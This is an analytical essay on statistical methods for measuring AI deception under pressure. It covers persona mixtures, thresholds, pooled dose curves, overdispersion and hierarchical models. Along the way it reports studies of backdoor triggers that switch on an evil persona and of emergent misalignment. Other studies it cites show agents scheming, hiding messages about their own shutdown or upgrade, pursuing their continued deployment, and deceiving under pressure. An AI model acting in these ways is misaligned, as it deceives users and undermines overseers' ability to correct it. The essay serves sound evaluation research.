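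A model of this kind doesn't have to choose a persona before it starts writing. Suppose the salesman has a probability of 30%, and the first sentence is four times as likely to come from him as from the accountant. His odds rise from 3/7 to 12/7, which is a probability of 63%, and later sentences change them again. If the model updates correctly at every word, its finished reports have the same distribution as if it had drawn a persona at the start and kept to it. The persona mixture is therefore compatible with an outcome that builds up over a run, as in Macar and colleagues' experiments with hinted answers.

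Real models don't always keep to one persona. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes in its reasoning, said no at the start of its answer, then apologised and said yes again. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to portray an Assistant about whom it had learned contradictory things. If so, one response can mix several tendencies, and sorting runs by persona would misclassify such a response whichever label it received.

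The persona selection model also doesn't favour either mechanism. An honest character in a novel may lie when the stakes are high enough, so a simulated Assistant could also have a threshold for lying. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting a model's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do, which is compatible with an Assistant that responds to pressure.

### Whether personas explain everything

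Marks and colleagues set out several views of how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's traits explain. In one view, the language model is like an operating system running a simulation, and every goal belongs to a character inside it. In the opposite view, the model is like a *shoggoth*, an alien creature from horror fiction, which plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop doing so. An intermediate possibility is a *router*, a simple mechanism that training has shaped to switch between personas. For example, a router could keep users engaged by changing persona whenever a user seemed bored, even if no persona had that aim.

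A router could deceive without any persona lying. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who pretends not to know, or it might learn to simulate Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up.

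A judge that looks for a gap between a model's reasoning and its answer, as in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, would probably label Alice's denial deceptive and Bob's honest, although both give the user the same false impression. If pressure made the model more likely to respond as Bob, users would be misled more often while the measured deception rate stayed flat.

One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes for other speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished user message that offered it either a probability problem or a request to help poison a city's water supply, depending on a coin flip. The model continued the message with the coin result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it consistently favoured the tasks it preferred, whereas the version without the later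 training was usually close to even. A shoggoth with preferences of its own could explain this, but so could the Assistant's traits carrying over into other characters, and Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle the question.

### Correlation and intervention

Two studies looked for personas inside the model. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can give a model a lasting disposition, which they call character, and that a persona is how this character shows in a particular run. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance in the role of an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant, then fine-tuned two models on the answers. Training on the evil answers produced much stronger misalignment than training on merely incorrect advice, and it hardly affected scores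 on a general knowledge test.

In another experiment, the team trained models to behave maliciously only if the prompt began with a trigger such as "SUDO". They then wrapped harmful requests in language that suited the evil persona. The two models gave usable harmful instructions for 89% and 95% of the requests when the trigger was present, and refused 95% and 97% of harmful requests when it was absent. A single word can switch a trained persona on almost completely, but because the trigger is either present or absent, the experiment reveals little about how a model would respond to gradual pressure.

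To link this behaviour to the model's internals, the team used *persona vectors*, directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as evil. The further a model's activations lay along the evil direction, the more evil its responses were. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, objects that this evidence is correlational, and Su and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. It is a serious one because they measured the activations while the model was producing its response, and evil text may produce "evil" activations whatever caused the model to write it. The objection doesn't apply to the fine-tuning comparisons, which are experiments with a control group.

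Nadaf instead changed the activations and observed the effect on behaviour. Nadaf first found the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning, by running the same responses through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the responses were the same, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The sets of directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped strongly.

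Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice and found that 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding increasing amounts of the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Adding a random direction of equal size had no effect.

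This is much stronger evidence that the directions matter, but it is less clear what they represent. Removing them also prevented the model from learning to give the bad advice itself, so the procedure may have destroyed its ability to portray any bad character. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, as the model wrote its answers, misalignment fell by just 36%, so other parts of the model may contribute to the behaviour. All the results come from one model and concern general misalignment, not deception specifically.

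The rates rising from 0.0% to 45.4% also form a pooled curve, because each one is an average over 83 groups of prompts. The groups may well respond at different strengths. After ordinary fine-tuning, the rate was zero in 25 groups and nearly one half in some others.

Even within one prompt, a smooth rise wouldn't show that the model was switching between characters, because adding a persona direction might make a reckless character appear more often or make the same character slightly more reckless each time. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that captures how far a model is operating as its usual Assistant. A model can be at any point along it, and movement away from the Assistant end predicts a drift into harmful or bizarre behaviour. If a model switches between two characters, its responses to one prompt should form two groups, with few halfway between them, and adding more of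 the persona direction should move responses from one group to the other.

Nadaf discusses two explanations of emergent misalignment that don't involve personas. In one, the model stores unrelated features so close together that training one also changes its neighbours. In the other, fine-tuning makes the model follow instructions more readily and perceive hostile intent more often.

### Telling a responder from a label

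An experimenter can easily invent a persona after the fact. If they attribute every deceptive report to a salesman persona, that persona's share of reports equals the deception rate at every dose, and the selection mechanism fits perfectly without explaining anything. The label is informative only if the experimenter can assign it without checking whether the report is deceptive, and if it then predicts something new.

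Stating a persona in the prompt avoids this circularity, but the model may not behave as the description implies. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments in which supplying a persona changed how strongly models preferred to conceal information. A persona described as "profit-maximising" still increased concealment when concealment worked against that goal. The description may therefore have prompted the model to play a type of character that conceals things, rather than an agent that pursues profit.

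Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured how consistently models keep to a stated persona. Four models each took on 100 personas and answered 30 moral questions ten times per persona, on a scale from 0 to 5. This design separates differences between personas from variation within one persona, much as τ and *s* separate differences between contexts from gradual change within one context. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the spread between the personas' average answers grew by 70% on average, while the consistency of repeated answers fell by 75%. Consistency also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so a large part of the loss was not due to harmful content.

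GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training damages a model's ability to represent distinct characters, in addition to any shift towards darker ones. In the mixture formula, such training changes how each persona responds, p(y|c), as well as how likely each persona is, p(c|x). Personas measured in one version of a model may therefore behave differently in the next.

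One way to test for personas that the prompt doesn't state is to compare two behaviours in the same run. Suppose the sales agent has to write both a report to investors and an email to a customer, and that at some dose each is deceptive half the time. If each run has a single persona that is either consistently honest or consistently deceptive, half the runs should contain two deceptive texts and half should contain none. If deception in one text is independent of deception in the other, a quarter of the runs should contain two deceptive texts, a quarter none, and half exactly one.

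The two texts might also match because the model continues a false story it has already begun. To rule this out, experimenters could stop each run after its opening sentences, before it contains anything false, and make two copies, one to write the report and the other to write the email. If the two texts still tended to match among runs with the same prompt, something in the opening would be shaping both.

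To learn how pressure acts, experimenters would have to vary it while holding the persona fixed, perhaps by fixing the activations' position along directions like Nadaf's. If the deception rate no longer changed with pressure, the pressure had worked by selecting personas. If the rate jumped at one level, that persona had a threshold. If it still rose gradually, either the persona itself was a graded responder or the directions had captured only part of it. A gradual rise would be the hardest outcome to interpret, because Nadaf's 36% result makes the second explanation a real possibility.

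## Differences between prompts, scenarios and models

Experimenters can't observe which persona produced a response, but they choose the prompts, scenarios and models and can record which ones they used for each response. They could therefore measure directly how much thresholds vary between contexts. Most studies instead report only a rate for each scenario or model at one or a few settings, and these rates can differ in three ways.

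Suppose the sales agent deceives in 10% of runs in one scenario and 60% in another, both at dose 4. The two scenarios may have curves of the same shape but different thresholds, so that the first also reaches 60% at a higher dose. They may differ only in level, with rates staying near 10% and 60% whatever the pressure. Or they may differ in slope, so that pressure matters much more in one scenario than in the other, or even reduces deception in one of them. Only different thresholds can turn a set of abrupt switches into a smooth pooled curve.

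### Rates in eleven environments

The largest collection of such rates comes from Järviniemi and colleagues, who drew the values of their twelve factors at random for every run and then fitted a logistic regression. In it, the probability of unsanctioned behaviour is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Each *c* is one factor's contribution and depends on that factor's value in the run. The team used the same contributions for all the models and environments it analysed together, but gave each model-environment pair its own intercept *b*. For example, if a conflict between the AI's goal and the company's adds 0.69 to the log-odds, it doubles the odds of unsanctioned behaviour in every pair, whether those odds start at 1 to 99 or 1 to 1.

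Under this equation, as with random intercepts, a difference in level is equivalent to a difference in threshold. This follows from assuming that each factor has the same effect in every context, so the fitted intercepts are not evidence that contexts differ in threshold rather than in slope.

The data also contain no variable that can serve as a dose. The instruction about independence comes closest. Its five versions range from an order to solve problems without human help to an order to defer to humans. But these versions have no natural spacing, and the regression estimates a separate number for each, so the study yields effect sizes rather than dose curves.

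The rates vary greatly. The next table gives them for five of the 23 models in eight of the eleven environments. In the first two, the model is a company's email assistant. In the chip purchase, it fails to send an email that the user asked for. In the safety review, it recommends deploying an AI system despite signs that the system gamed its tests.

| Unsanctioned behaviour (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
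|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant, alert | 89 | 83 | 0 | 92 | 51 |
| Email assistant, leak to a supposed official | 0 | 5 | 0 | 77 | 6 |
| Chip purchase | 59 | 15 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| Safety review | 0 | 52 | 1 | 63 | 100 |
| Hides message about ending the AI | 3 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 2 |
| Hides message about cancelling its upgrade | 4 | 5 | 0 | 21 | 2 |
| Hides message about cancelling its rollout | 3 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
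| Fails to flag an automated error | 30 | 47 | 21 | 17 | 9 |

In 74 of the 253 pairs, the model never showed unsanctioned behavior. A model's rate in one environment also does not reliably predict its rate in another. Haiku 4.5 has a rate of 59% in the chip purchase and 0% in the safety review, while Llama 3.3 has rates of 0% and 100%, respectively. No single ranking of models or of environments fits these figures, which is a good reason to give each pair its own intercept.

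Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved at least once in all eleven environments, so its spread is easy to calculate. The log-odds of its eleven rates have a standard deviation of about 1.6. If each level of pressure doubled the odds of deception, that would be equivalent to about 2.3 levels of pressure. By the slope formula for logistic regression, the curve within each environment would then be about 1.4 times as steep as the curve averaged over all eleven.

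This estimate is rough because several of the environments are variations on one scenario, and each rate averages over thousands of combinations of factors. Some of the spread also has little to do with willingness to misbehave. Many models failed to read all the transcripts in the safety review, which probably explains much of Llama's 100%. In the chip purchase, the "unsanctioned" response was often a request for the user to confirm.

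### Factors that work differently in different places

Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 pairs to check whether each factor had the same effect everywhere. The slopes differed, some of them in sign. Instructing the model to pursue a goal, or creating a goal conflict, increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. The effects of threats to the AI were less consistent, and those of human oversight less consistent still. Adding irrelevant material to the environment increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and hardly affected it in Google's.

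Even the consistent factors vary in strength. In the chip purchase, the Claude 4.5 models almost never misbehaved unless the scenario contained a goal conflict, which it did in about 75% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 53% therefore combines about 71% with a conflict and almost 0% without one. When the team left out this environment and three others in which the right action was debatable, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts were much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

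The team describes a better approach, in which each environment has its own sensitivity to each factor, drawn from a distribution around the model's typical sensitivity. They judged that this hierarchical model would need many more environments than they could build.

The researchers also tested how much the shared-effects regression misses. For some pairs, they ran a sample of configurations 30 times each to find how well the configuration could predict the outcome at best. A version of the regression with extra, environment-specific factors captured roughly half of the predictable variation on average, and the twelve-factor version often captured much less. In the safety review, gpt-oss-120b's outcome seemed to depend heavily on which transcripts the software happened to pick, which neither version included as a factor.

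### Four hundred scenarios, one rate

Eleven environments are too few to show how thresholds are distributed. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) tested five models in 400 scenarios. Each scenario gives an agent an ordinary task, and a judge checks for *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the agent is supposed to do. The models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs when the prompt contained no extra incentive. Pressure alone, such as a warning that the agent would be replaced if it failed, added 2.0 to 8.5 percentage points. Stating a long-term goal, such as securing the agent's continued deployment, raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in four of the models.

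These results give rates under different conditions but no information about thresholds. Markov's inequality adds little, because no rate is close enough to 0% or 100%.

The team kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it when given both a long-term goal and a hint. This selection would complicate a more detailed analysis, because the thresholds in the remaining scenarios are probably lower and closer together than those in ordinary use.

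The judge's reliability is uncertain too. On runs that people had also labelled, its accuracy and precision (the share of flagged runs that people also considered scheming) were both 83.03%, and its recall (the share of scheming runs that it flagged) was 100%. These figures are compatible only if the judge flagged every run in the comparison, including the 17% that people considered innocent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognise an innocent run, and some of the scheming at baseline may be false alarms.

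### New wording and new content

Rewording a prompt seems to matter much less than changing its content. Järviniemi and colleagues varied several details specific to each environment, such as how precisely the prompt described the task, and analysed them separately from their main regression. Phrasing the user's instructions differently had practically no effect on unsanctioned behaviour. Details that bore on the task, such as the instructions on when to escalate a problem and whether a security alert had a theatrical tone, had large effects.

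The rates for the message-hiding scenarios fit this pattern. For each of the 23 models, the three rates are within five percentage points of each other, even though one message recommends shutting the AI down and another only recommends cancelling its upgrade. The email-assistant scenarios also share a setting, but they tempt the model to do different things, and Haiku 4.5's rate is 89% in one and 0% in another. Averaging over rewordings of one scenario may therefore flatten the curve very little, while averaging over different scenarios could flatten it a lot.

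*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similar contrast in economic and coordination games played by twelve small open-weight models. Presenting the same information in another form, such as giving the history of play as prose instead of a table, changed behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, such as by giving the players a self-interested persona, did so in 56 of 111.

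A wording effect that is small on average can still be very large for a particular model and task. Listing the two available actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Phi-3 normally reached a shared convention in 90% of runs of a naming game, but it never did when the persona description appeared as a table.

Both studies could also have missed shifts in thresholds. If rewording a prompt moves its threshold from dose 5 to dose 6, a step responder still has a rate of 0% at dose 2 and 100% at dose 9, and only a test between 5 and 6 would reveal the change. Many of the models in these studies started at or near 0% or 100%, where such a shift could go unnoticed. Järviniemi and colleagues found an average effect near zero, which could also conceal rewordings that raise the rate in some configurations and lower it in others. So the evidence against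 a large spread between prompt variants is encouraging but incomplete.

### Separate curves for eight questions

Observing thresholds requires measuring the rate for each context at many doses. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) collected such data in *Conditional misalignment*, although their dose was the share of insecure code in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, from 0% to 100% insecure code, and trained at least three models per mixture with different random seeds. They asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for, and sampled 100 answers to each.

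In one version of the test, a system prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, which made the questions resemble the training data. The average rate of misaligned answers across the eight questions rose steadily as the share of insecure code grew.

| Misaligned answers with the code format (%) | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

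On some questions, misalignment followed the average. On others, it appeared abruptly once the share of insecure code passed a certain point, or peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. To check that the peaks weren't noise, the team trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

The questions with abrupt changes could produce a smooth curve when pooled, but the questions that peak and then decline can't be step responders. The steady average therefore combines different thresholds and, more surprisingly, different curve shapes.

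The code-format instruction seems to make misalignment appear at a much lower share of insecure code. Without it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every mixture up to 90% insecure code, although training on insecure code alone does cause emergent misalignment. In a typical test with the instruction, misalignment is already common at 20% insecure code.

As with training runs of different sizes, each dose produces a new model, so none of these thresholds is a property of a single model. The judges also looked for misaligned answers in general, not just deceptive ones.

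Dubiński and colleagues also found large differences between models that varied only in their random seed. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under a system prompt that asked for an unexpected character in roleplay. They then changed the system prompt to ask for funny roleplay and asked each copy its name. Some copies never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of 1,000 answers. The team compared the copies at a single setting, so the results show that their rates differ but not how those rates change across settings. Still, training the same model more than once can produce a population of models that behave differently.

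### A pooled curve that matches no model

Averaging over models can mislead in more ways than averaging over thresholds. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs were penalties, and the team multiplied them all by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory this makes no difference, because it only changes the units.

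All five models changed their behaviour, but in different ways.

| Cooperation rate (%) | Lowest | Highest | Course as the payoffs grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | Falls, then recovers |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 | High throughout |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 | Rises, then levels off |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 | Rises steeply |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9 | 49.4 | Falls slightly |

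The average over the five models moves by only 15.4 percentage points, though three of the models each move by more. Han and colleagues conclude that the pooled curve describes an artificial agent that no real model resembles. Most of the average's movement comes from Grok, whose 64-point range can shift a five-model average by almost 13 points. GPT-5.5 similarly contributed a large part of the average rise in *SWE-DeceptionBench*.

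Overall, the models differ in the direction and shape of their responses, not just in their thresholds. Six of the ten pairs of models have negatively correlated curves, which different thresholds alone can't explain, because two curves that never fall as the dose rises can't be negatively correlated across doses. Chance could account for some of the negative correlations, since Claude's and Qwen's rates hardly change with dose.

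The same problem occurs within a single model. Each prompt told the player that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest payoff scales, Gemini cooperated 46 points *less* when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish, and at larger scales it cooperated 22 points more. The gap between the personas therefore changed by 68 points, so the cooperation rate of at least one persona must have changed by 34 points or more. Gemini's overall rate, which averages over both personas, never varied by more than 19 points. The range of cooperation rates also differed by a factor of about two across the five prompt languages, although the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the goal differently from the others.

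Some of the games look more like all-or-nothing responses. Qwen and Grok often cooperated in every round of a game or in none, whereas Claude usually cooperated in some rounds and defected in others. Grok's steep rise therefore came largely from games switching from complete defection to complete cooperation. But the games at each payoff scale differ in language and persona as well as by chance, so it isn't clear whether the all-or-nothing responders are prompts or samples. A model may also repeat its earlier moves, which would make whole games uniform even if its first move was close to a coin toss.

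### Thresholds in a bargaining game

Bin Tareaf provides the clearest evidence of models with different thresholds. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both normally get nothing. Bin Tareaf showed each model a fixed series of nine offers between 10 and 50 points, then repeated the series in a version that gave the responder 40 points for rejecting. In that version, a responder who wants the most points should reject every offer up to 37 and accept anything above 40.

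R1-Distill, the only one of the twelve models trained specifically for reasoning, was also the only one to put its threshold where it would earn the most points. It rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Its rejection rate fell almost all the way between two neighbouring offers, so it is close to a step responder in this game. When rejecting low offers began to earn more points than accepting them, two other models moved their thresholds in the right direction and two moved them in the wrong direction. Three had no clear threshold in the new version, including Qwen3-8B, which accepted all 540 offers across the two versions and repeatedly took 10 points when it could have had 40.

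Bin Tareaf reports where the threshold lay for six models in the version that paid for rejection. The highest offers they still rejected were 10, 30, 33, 37, 40 and 45 points. If all six switched as cleanly as R1-Distill, their average would look like this:

| Offer | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reject | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
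| Average rejection rate (%) | 100 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 50 | 33 | 17 | 0 |

This is the mixture of thresholds in its simplest form, with models as the responders and a curve that falls instead of rising. The average reaches 50% at an offer of 37, the last one a responder should clearly refuse. Four of the six models had thresholds that lost them points, but someone who saw only the average might conclude that the models follow the incentive with some random error.

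## Recovering a curve for each context

In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, GPT-5.5 gave one response to each of 120 prompts under pressure, and 66 of those responses were deceptive. A second response to each prompt would help show whether the prompts differ in how often they produce deception. If some prompts always produce deception and the rest never do, the same 66 prompts would produce it again. If every prompt has a 55% chance of producing it, only about 36 prompts would produce it twice, and about 59 would produce it once.

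### Two samples from each context

Let *p* be the deception rate in a randomly chosen context at a fixed dose, and *R* the average of *p* over all contexts. A single sample is deceptive with probability *R* however much the contexts differ, so one sample per context can only reveal *R*. Two samples from the same context are both deceptive with probability *p*², and averaging this over contexts gives

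P(both deceptive) = average of p² = R² + Var(p)

where Var(*p*) is the variance of the rates between contexts. At *R* = 50%, this probability is 25% if every context has a rate of 50%. For step responders it is 50%, because half the contexts deceive every time and the other half never do.

The variance is at most *R*(1 − *R*), which it reaches when every context has a rate of 0% or 100%. Dividing by this maximum gives a ratio that runs from 0 for identical contexts to 1 for step responders:

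ρ = Var(p) / [R(1 − R)]

The ratio is also the correlation between two samples from the same context. If *D* is the share of contexts whose two samples disagree, then ρ = 1 − *D*/[2*R*(1 − *R*)]. With forty contexts and *R* near 50%, the standard error of this estimate can be as large as 0.16, which is small enough to distinguish the two extremes but too large to estimate intermediate values precisely.

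With *m* samples from each context, differences between contexts make the number of deceptive samples vary more than coin tosses would. Statisticians call this *overdispersion*. The variance of the number is

m R(1 − R) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 20 samples at *R* = 50%, the variance is 5 if ρ = 0, 24 if ρ = 0.2 and 100 if ρ = 1. This formula holds for any distribution of rates. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters *a* and *b* and can be flat, single-peaked or concentrated at both ends. The counts then follow a *beta-binomial* distribution, and ρ = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

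Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, use a closely related model. They assume that each group of prompts with similar meanings shares one success rate, and they start from a flat beta distribution for that rate, which corresponds to ρ = 1/3. On sets of adversarial prompts, they found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same range applied to forty versions of the manager's message, they would count as only about 7 to 31 independent contexts.

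Different populations can have the same ratio. At *R* = 50%, ρ is 0.5 if half the contexts have a deception rate of 15% and half have a rate of 85%. It is also 0.5 if half the contexts have a rate of 50%, a quarter have a rate of 0% and a quarter have a rate of 100%. Two samples per context can't distinguish these populations, but 20 can, because many contexts would produce about ten deceptive samples only in the second population.

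In the normal model, the ratio supplies exactly what the pooled curve lacks. Two runs in the same context share its threshold but have independent noise, so their hurdles have a correlation of τ²/(*s*² + τ²). At the median dose, this gives

ρ = (2/π) arcsin(τ²/(s² + τ²))

We can get *s*² + τ² from the pooled curve, and the ratio shows how much of that sum comes from τ. Populations A and B, whose pooled curves were indistinguishable, have ratios of 0.82 and 0. A high ratio doesn't prove that the contexts switch abruptly, since contexts that respond gradually can also divide into two groups at one dose. For example, the ratio is 0.59 when *s* = 1 and τ = 2.

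Judge errors also affect the ratio. If a judge mislabels 6% of responses at random, which matches the error rate in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, a context where the model never deceives has a measured rate of 6%, and one where it always deceives has a measured rate of 94%. For step responders at *R* = 50%, the ratio then falls from 1 to 0.77. Errors that recur in particular contexts raise the ratio, because a judge that always misreads one scenario makes the model look perfectly consistent there. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose a regression that can detect such errors by comparing the scores of several graders, human or automated, with a term for each combination of grader and item.

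### Every context at every dose

If the ratio is high at one dose, the contexts may have different thresholds, or they may have different rates that hardly change with the dose. Experimenters can find out which by testing the same contexts at other doses. In a *crossed design*, they test every context at every dose and take several samples for each combination, or cell.

Sampling each of 40 contexts 20 times at each of seven doses takes 5,600 runs. If the true rate for a context at a given dose is 50%, the estimated rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 11 percentage points. Halving this error would require 80 samples per context at each dose, or 22,400 runs in total.

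Cells near 0% or 100% are more informative than this error suggests. With no deception in 20 samples, the rate is below 14% with 95% confidence. If a context has 0 deceptive samples out of 20 at dose 4 and 20 out of 20 at dose 5, its rate probably rises from below 14% to above 86% within one level. In the normal model, this means that *s* is less than about 0.46 levels. With 80 samples per cell, the limit would be about 0.28. To find out whether the change is even more abrupt, the experimenters would learn more from adding doses between 4 and 5 than from adding samples.

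The experimenters can also work in two stages. They can first run two samples per cell, which takes only 560 runs and shows roughly where each context switches. They can then concentrate the remaining runs on the doses around each context's switching point.

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) used a small crossed design to study whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. They presented each of 20 requests, most of them potentially harmful, as part of a safety evaluation, as a live user's message, and with no such information. Each version came in two wordings, and they drew seven responses to each wording, or 840 per model. Because every request appears under all three framings, differences between requests can't distort the comparison, though the framings are not doses of one variable.

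OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation framing and 47.5% under the neutral one. The refusal rate was higher under the evaluation framing for 12 of the 20 requests and the same for five. Harmful compliance was much more concentrated. It occurred in 48 of the 840 responses, and 29 of these came from a single request. The model complied with that request in 69% of its 42 responses and with the other requests in about 2%, so the average of 5.7% represents neither rate well. Only eight requests produced any harmful compliance, and if the remaining 19 cases were spread evenly over the other seven, ρ is about 0.4.

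### Giving each context its own curve in one model

A *hierarchical model* avoids the choice between fitting each context separately and fitting one curve to all the data. It estimates the individual curves and the distribution they come from at the same time. For deception rates, it could take the form

ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = βᵢ(d − θᵢ)

where context *i* has its own threshold θᵢ and its own slope βᵢ. The thresholds come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the slopes come from another distribution. *Random* thresholds and slopes are ones that vary between contexts in this way. A population of step responders would have very large slopes, while a population that shares one gradual tendency would have moderate slopes and a small τ.

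The estimate for each context combines its own data with the pattern in the others. This is called *partial pooling*. Suppose the average threshold is 5, τ is 1, and one context's own data suggest a threshold of 7 with a standard error of 1. The two values get equal weight, so the combined estimate is 6. If the standard error were 0.25, the estimate would be 6.9.

A model with only a random intercept lets the contexts have different thresholds but gives them all the same slope. Suppose that in half the contexts the rate climbs from 10% to 90% within one level of pressure, and in the other half the same climb takes ten levels. The slopes differ by a factor of ten, and a random-intercept model would estimate a single slope that fits neither half. It also can't represent deception that falls with pressure in some contexts and rises in others. If slopes can be negative or close to zero, it is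 better to give each context a random intercept and slope than a random threshold and slope, because a flat curve has no meaningful threshold.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute provide software for fitting such models to AI evaluations. They designed the method partly for expensive tests of agents, with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The method is *Bayesian*, meaning that the researcher starts with a *prior distribution* over the plausible values of each quantity, then updates it with the data. The software can also compare models by estimating how well each would predict new data, which a researcher could use to test whether letting slopes vary improves on a random intercept alone.

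In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had estimated success rates of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all questions would give about 78%, because most test reasoning. The hierarchical model instead put overall performance midway between the two rates. A pooled deception curve involves the same choice of weighting, since a scenario with many prompt variants can dominate an average over prompts.

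A study of thresholds would need to change two details of this example. It uses only one response to each question, so it can't separate differences between questions from randomness in the answers. It also uses a prior under which the two areas differ by only around 0.1 in log-odds. The real difference was about 1.8, and thousands of answers outweighed the prior. In a small deception experiment, such a prior would favour similar thresholds and attribute more of the pooled width to gradual responses within contexts, biasing the result the study is meant to estimate.

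The prior also matters if contexts switch from never deceptive to always deceptive between two neighbouring doses. If a context has 0 deceptive samples out of 20 at one dose and 20 out of 20 at the next, the data put a lower limit on its slope but no upper limit. The fitted slope then depends on the prior and on the slopes of other contexts, so researchers should report the lower limit as well as the average.

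*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies hierarchical models to 29,923 results from 54 language models, 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks, and 13 *scaffolds*, the programs that let a language model act as an agent. It includes separate terms for how well each model does on each benchmark and how well it works with each scaffold on that benchmark. These interactions can change the ranking of models even when their average abilities stay the same. A random slope in a deception study similarly allows pressure to affect each context differently.

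*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* applied HiBayES models to question-answering and agent benchmarks. On the agent benchmark, the models' estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results.

Hierarchical models still need enough contexts. Burnat and Davidson chose an ordinary regression with adjusted standard errors for their main analysis, because 20 requests are too few to estimate the variation between requests well. Even if an experimenter could measure 20 normally distributed thresholds exactly, the 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 24% below the estimate to 46% above it. With 40 contexts, it would run from 18% below to 28% above. More samples per context can't narrow these intervals.

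### Why a variance peak can mislead

Even within a single context, the model can be in either of two states, acting as the honest accountant in some runs and the deceptive salesman in others. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* examines a statistical test for such states. The test comes from research on hearing, and "consciousness" in this sense means only that information becomes available for report and use. In the version adapted to language models, the dose is the number of clues a text gives about an unnamed concept, such as an animal. The outcome is a number calculated from the model's activations, and it should rise as the model recognises the concept.

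The graded family of models assumes that the outcome varies around an average that rises along a logistic curve. Its standard deviation is a straight-line function of the average, so the variance can rise, fall or dip in the middle as the dose grows, but it can't peak there. The two-state family assumes that each run is in a low or a high state and that more clues make the high state more likely. If a share *A* of runs is in the high state, the states are a distance Δ apart, and the variance within each is σ², the total variance is

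σ² + A(1 − A)Δ²

This is greatest when half the runs are in each state. A variance peak at middle doses therefore favours the two-state family.

However, the original graded model gives every concept the same threshold. If thresholds differ, graded responses can form two groups at middle doses, as they did in the simulations of ERK in human cells. In simulations of graded responses, the original pair of models wrongly indicated two states in 989 of 12,000 datasets. At the setting with the widest spread of thresholds, this error occurred in 651 of 1,000 datasets.

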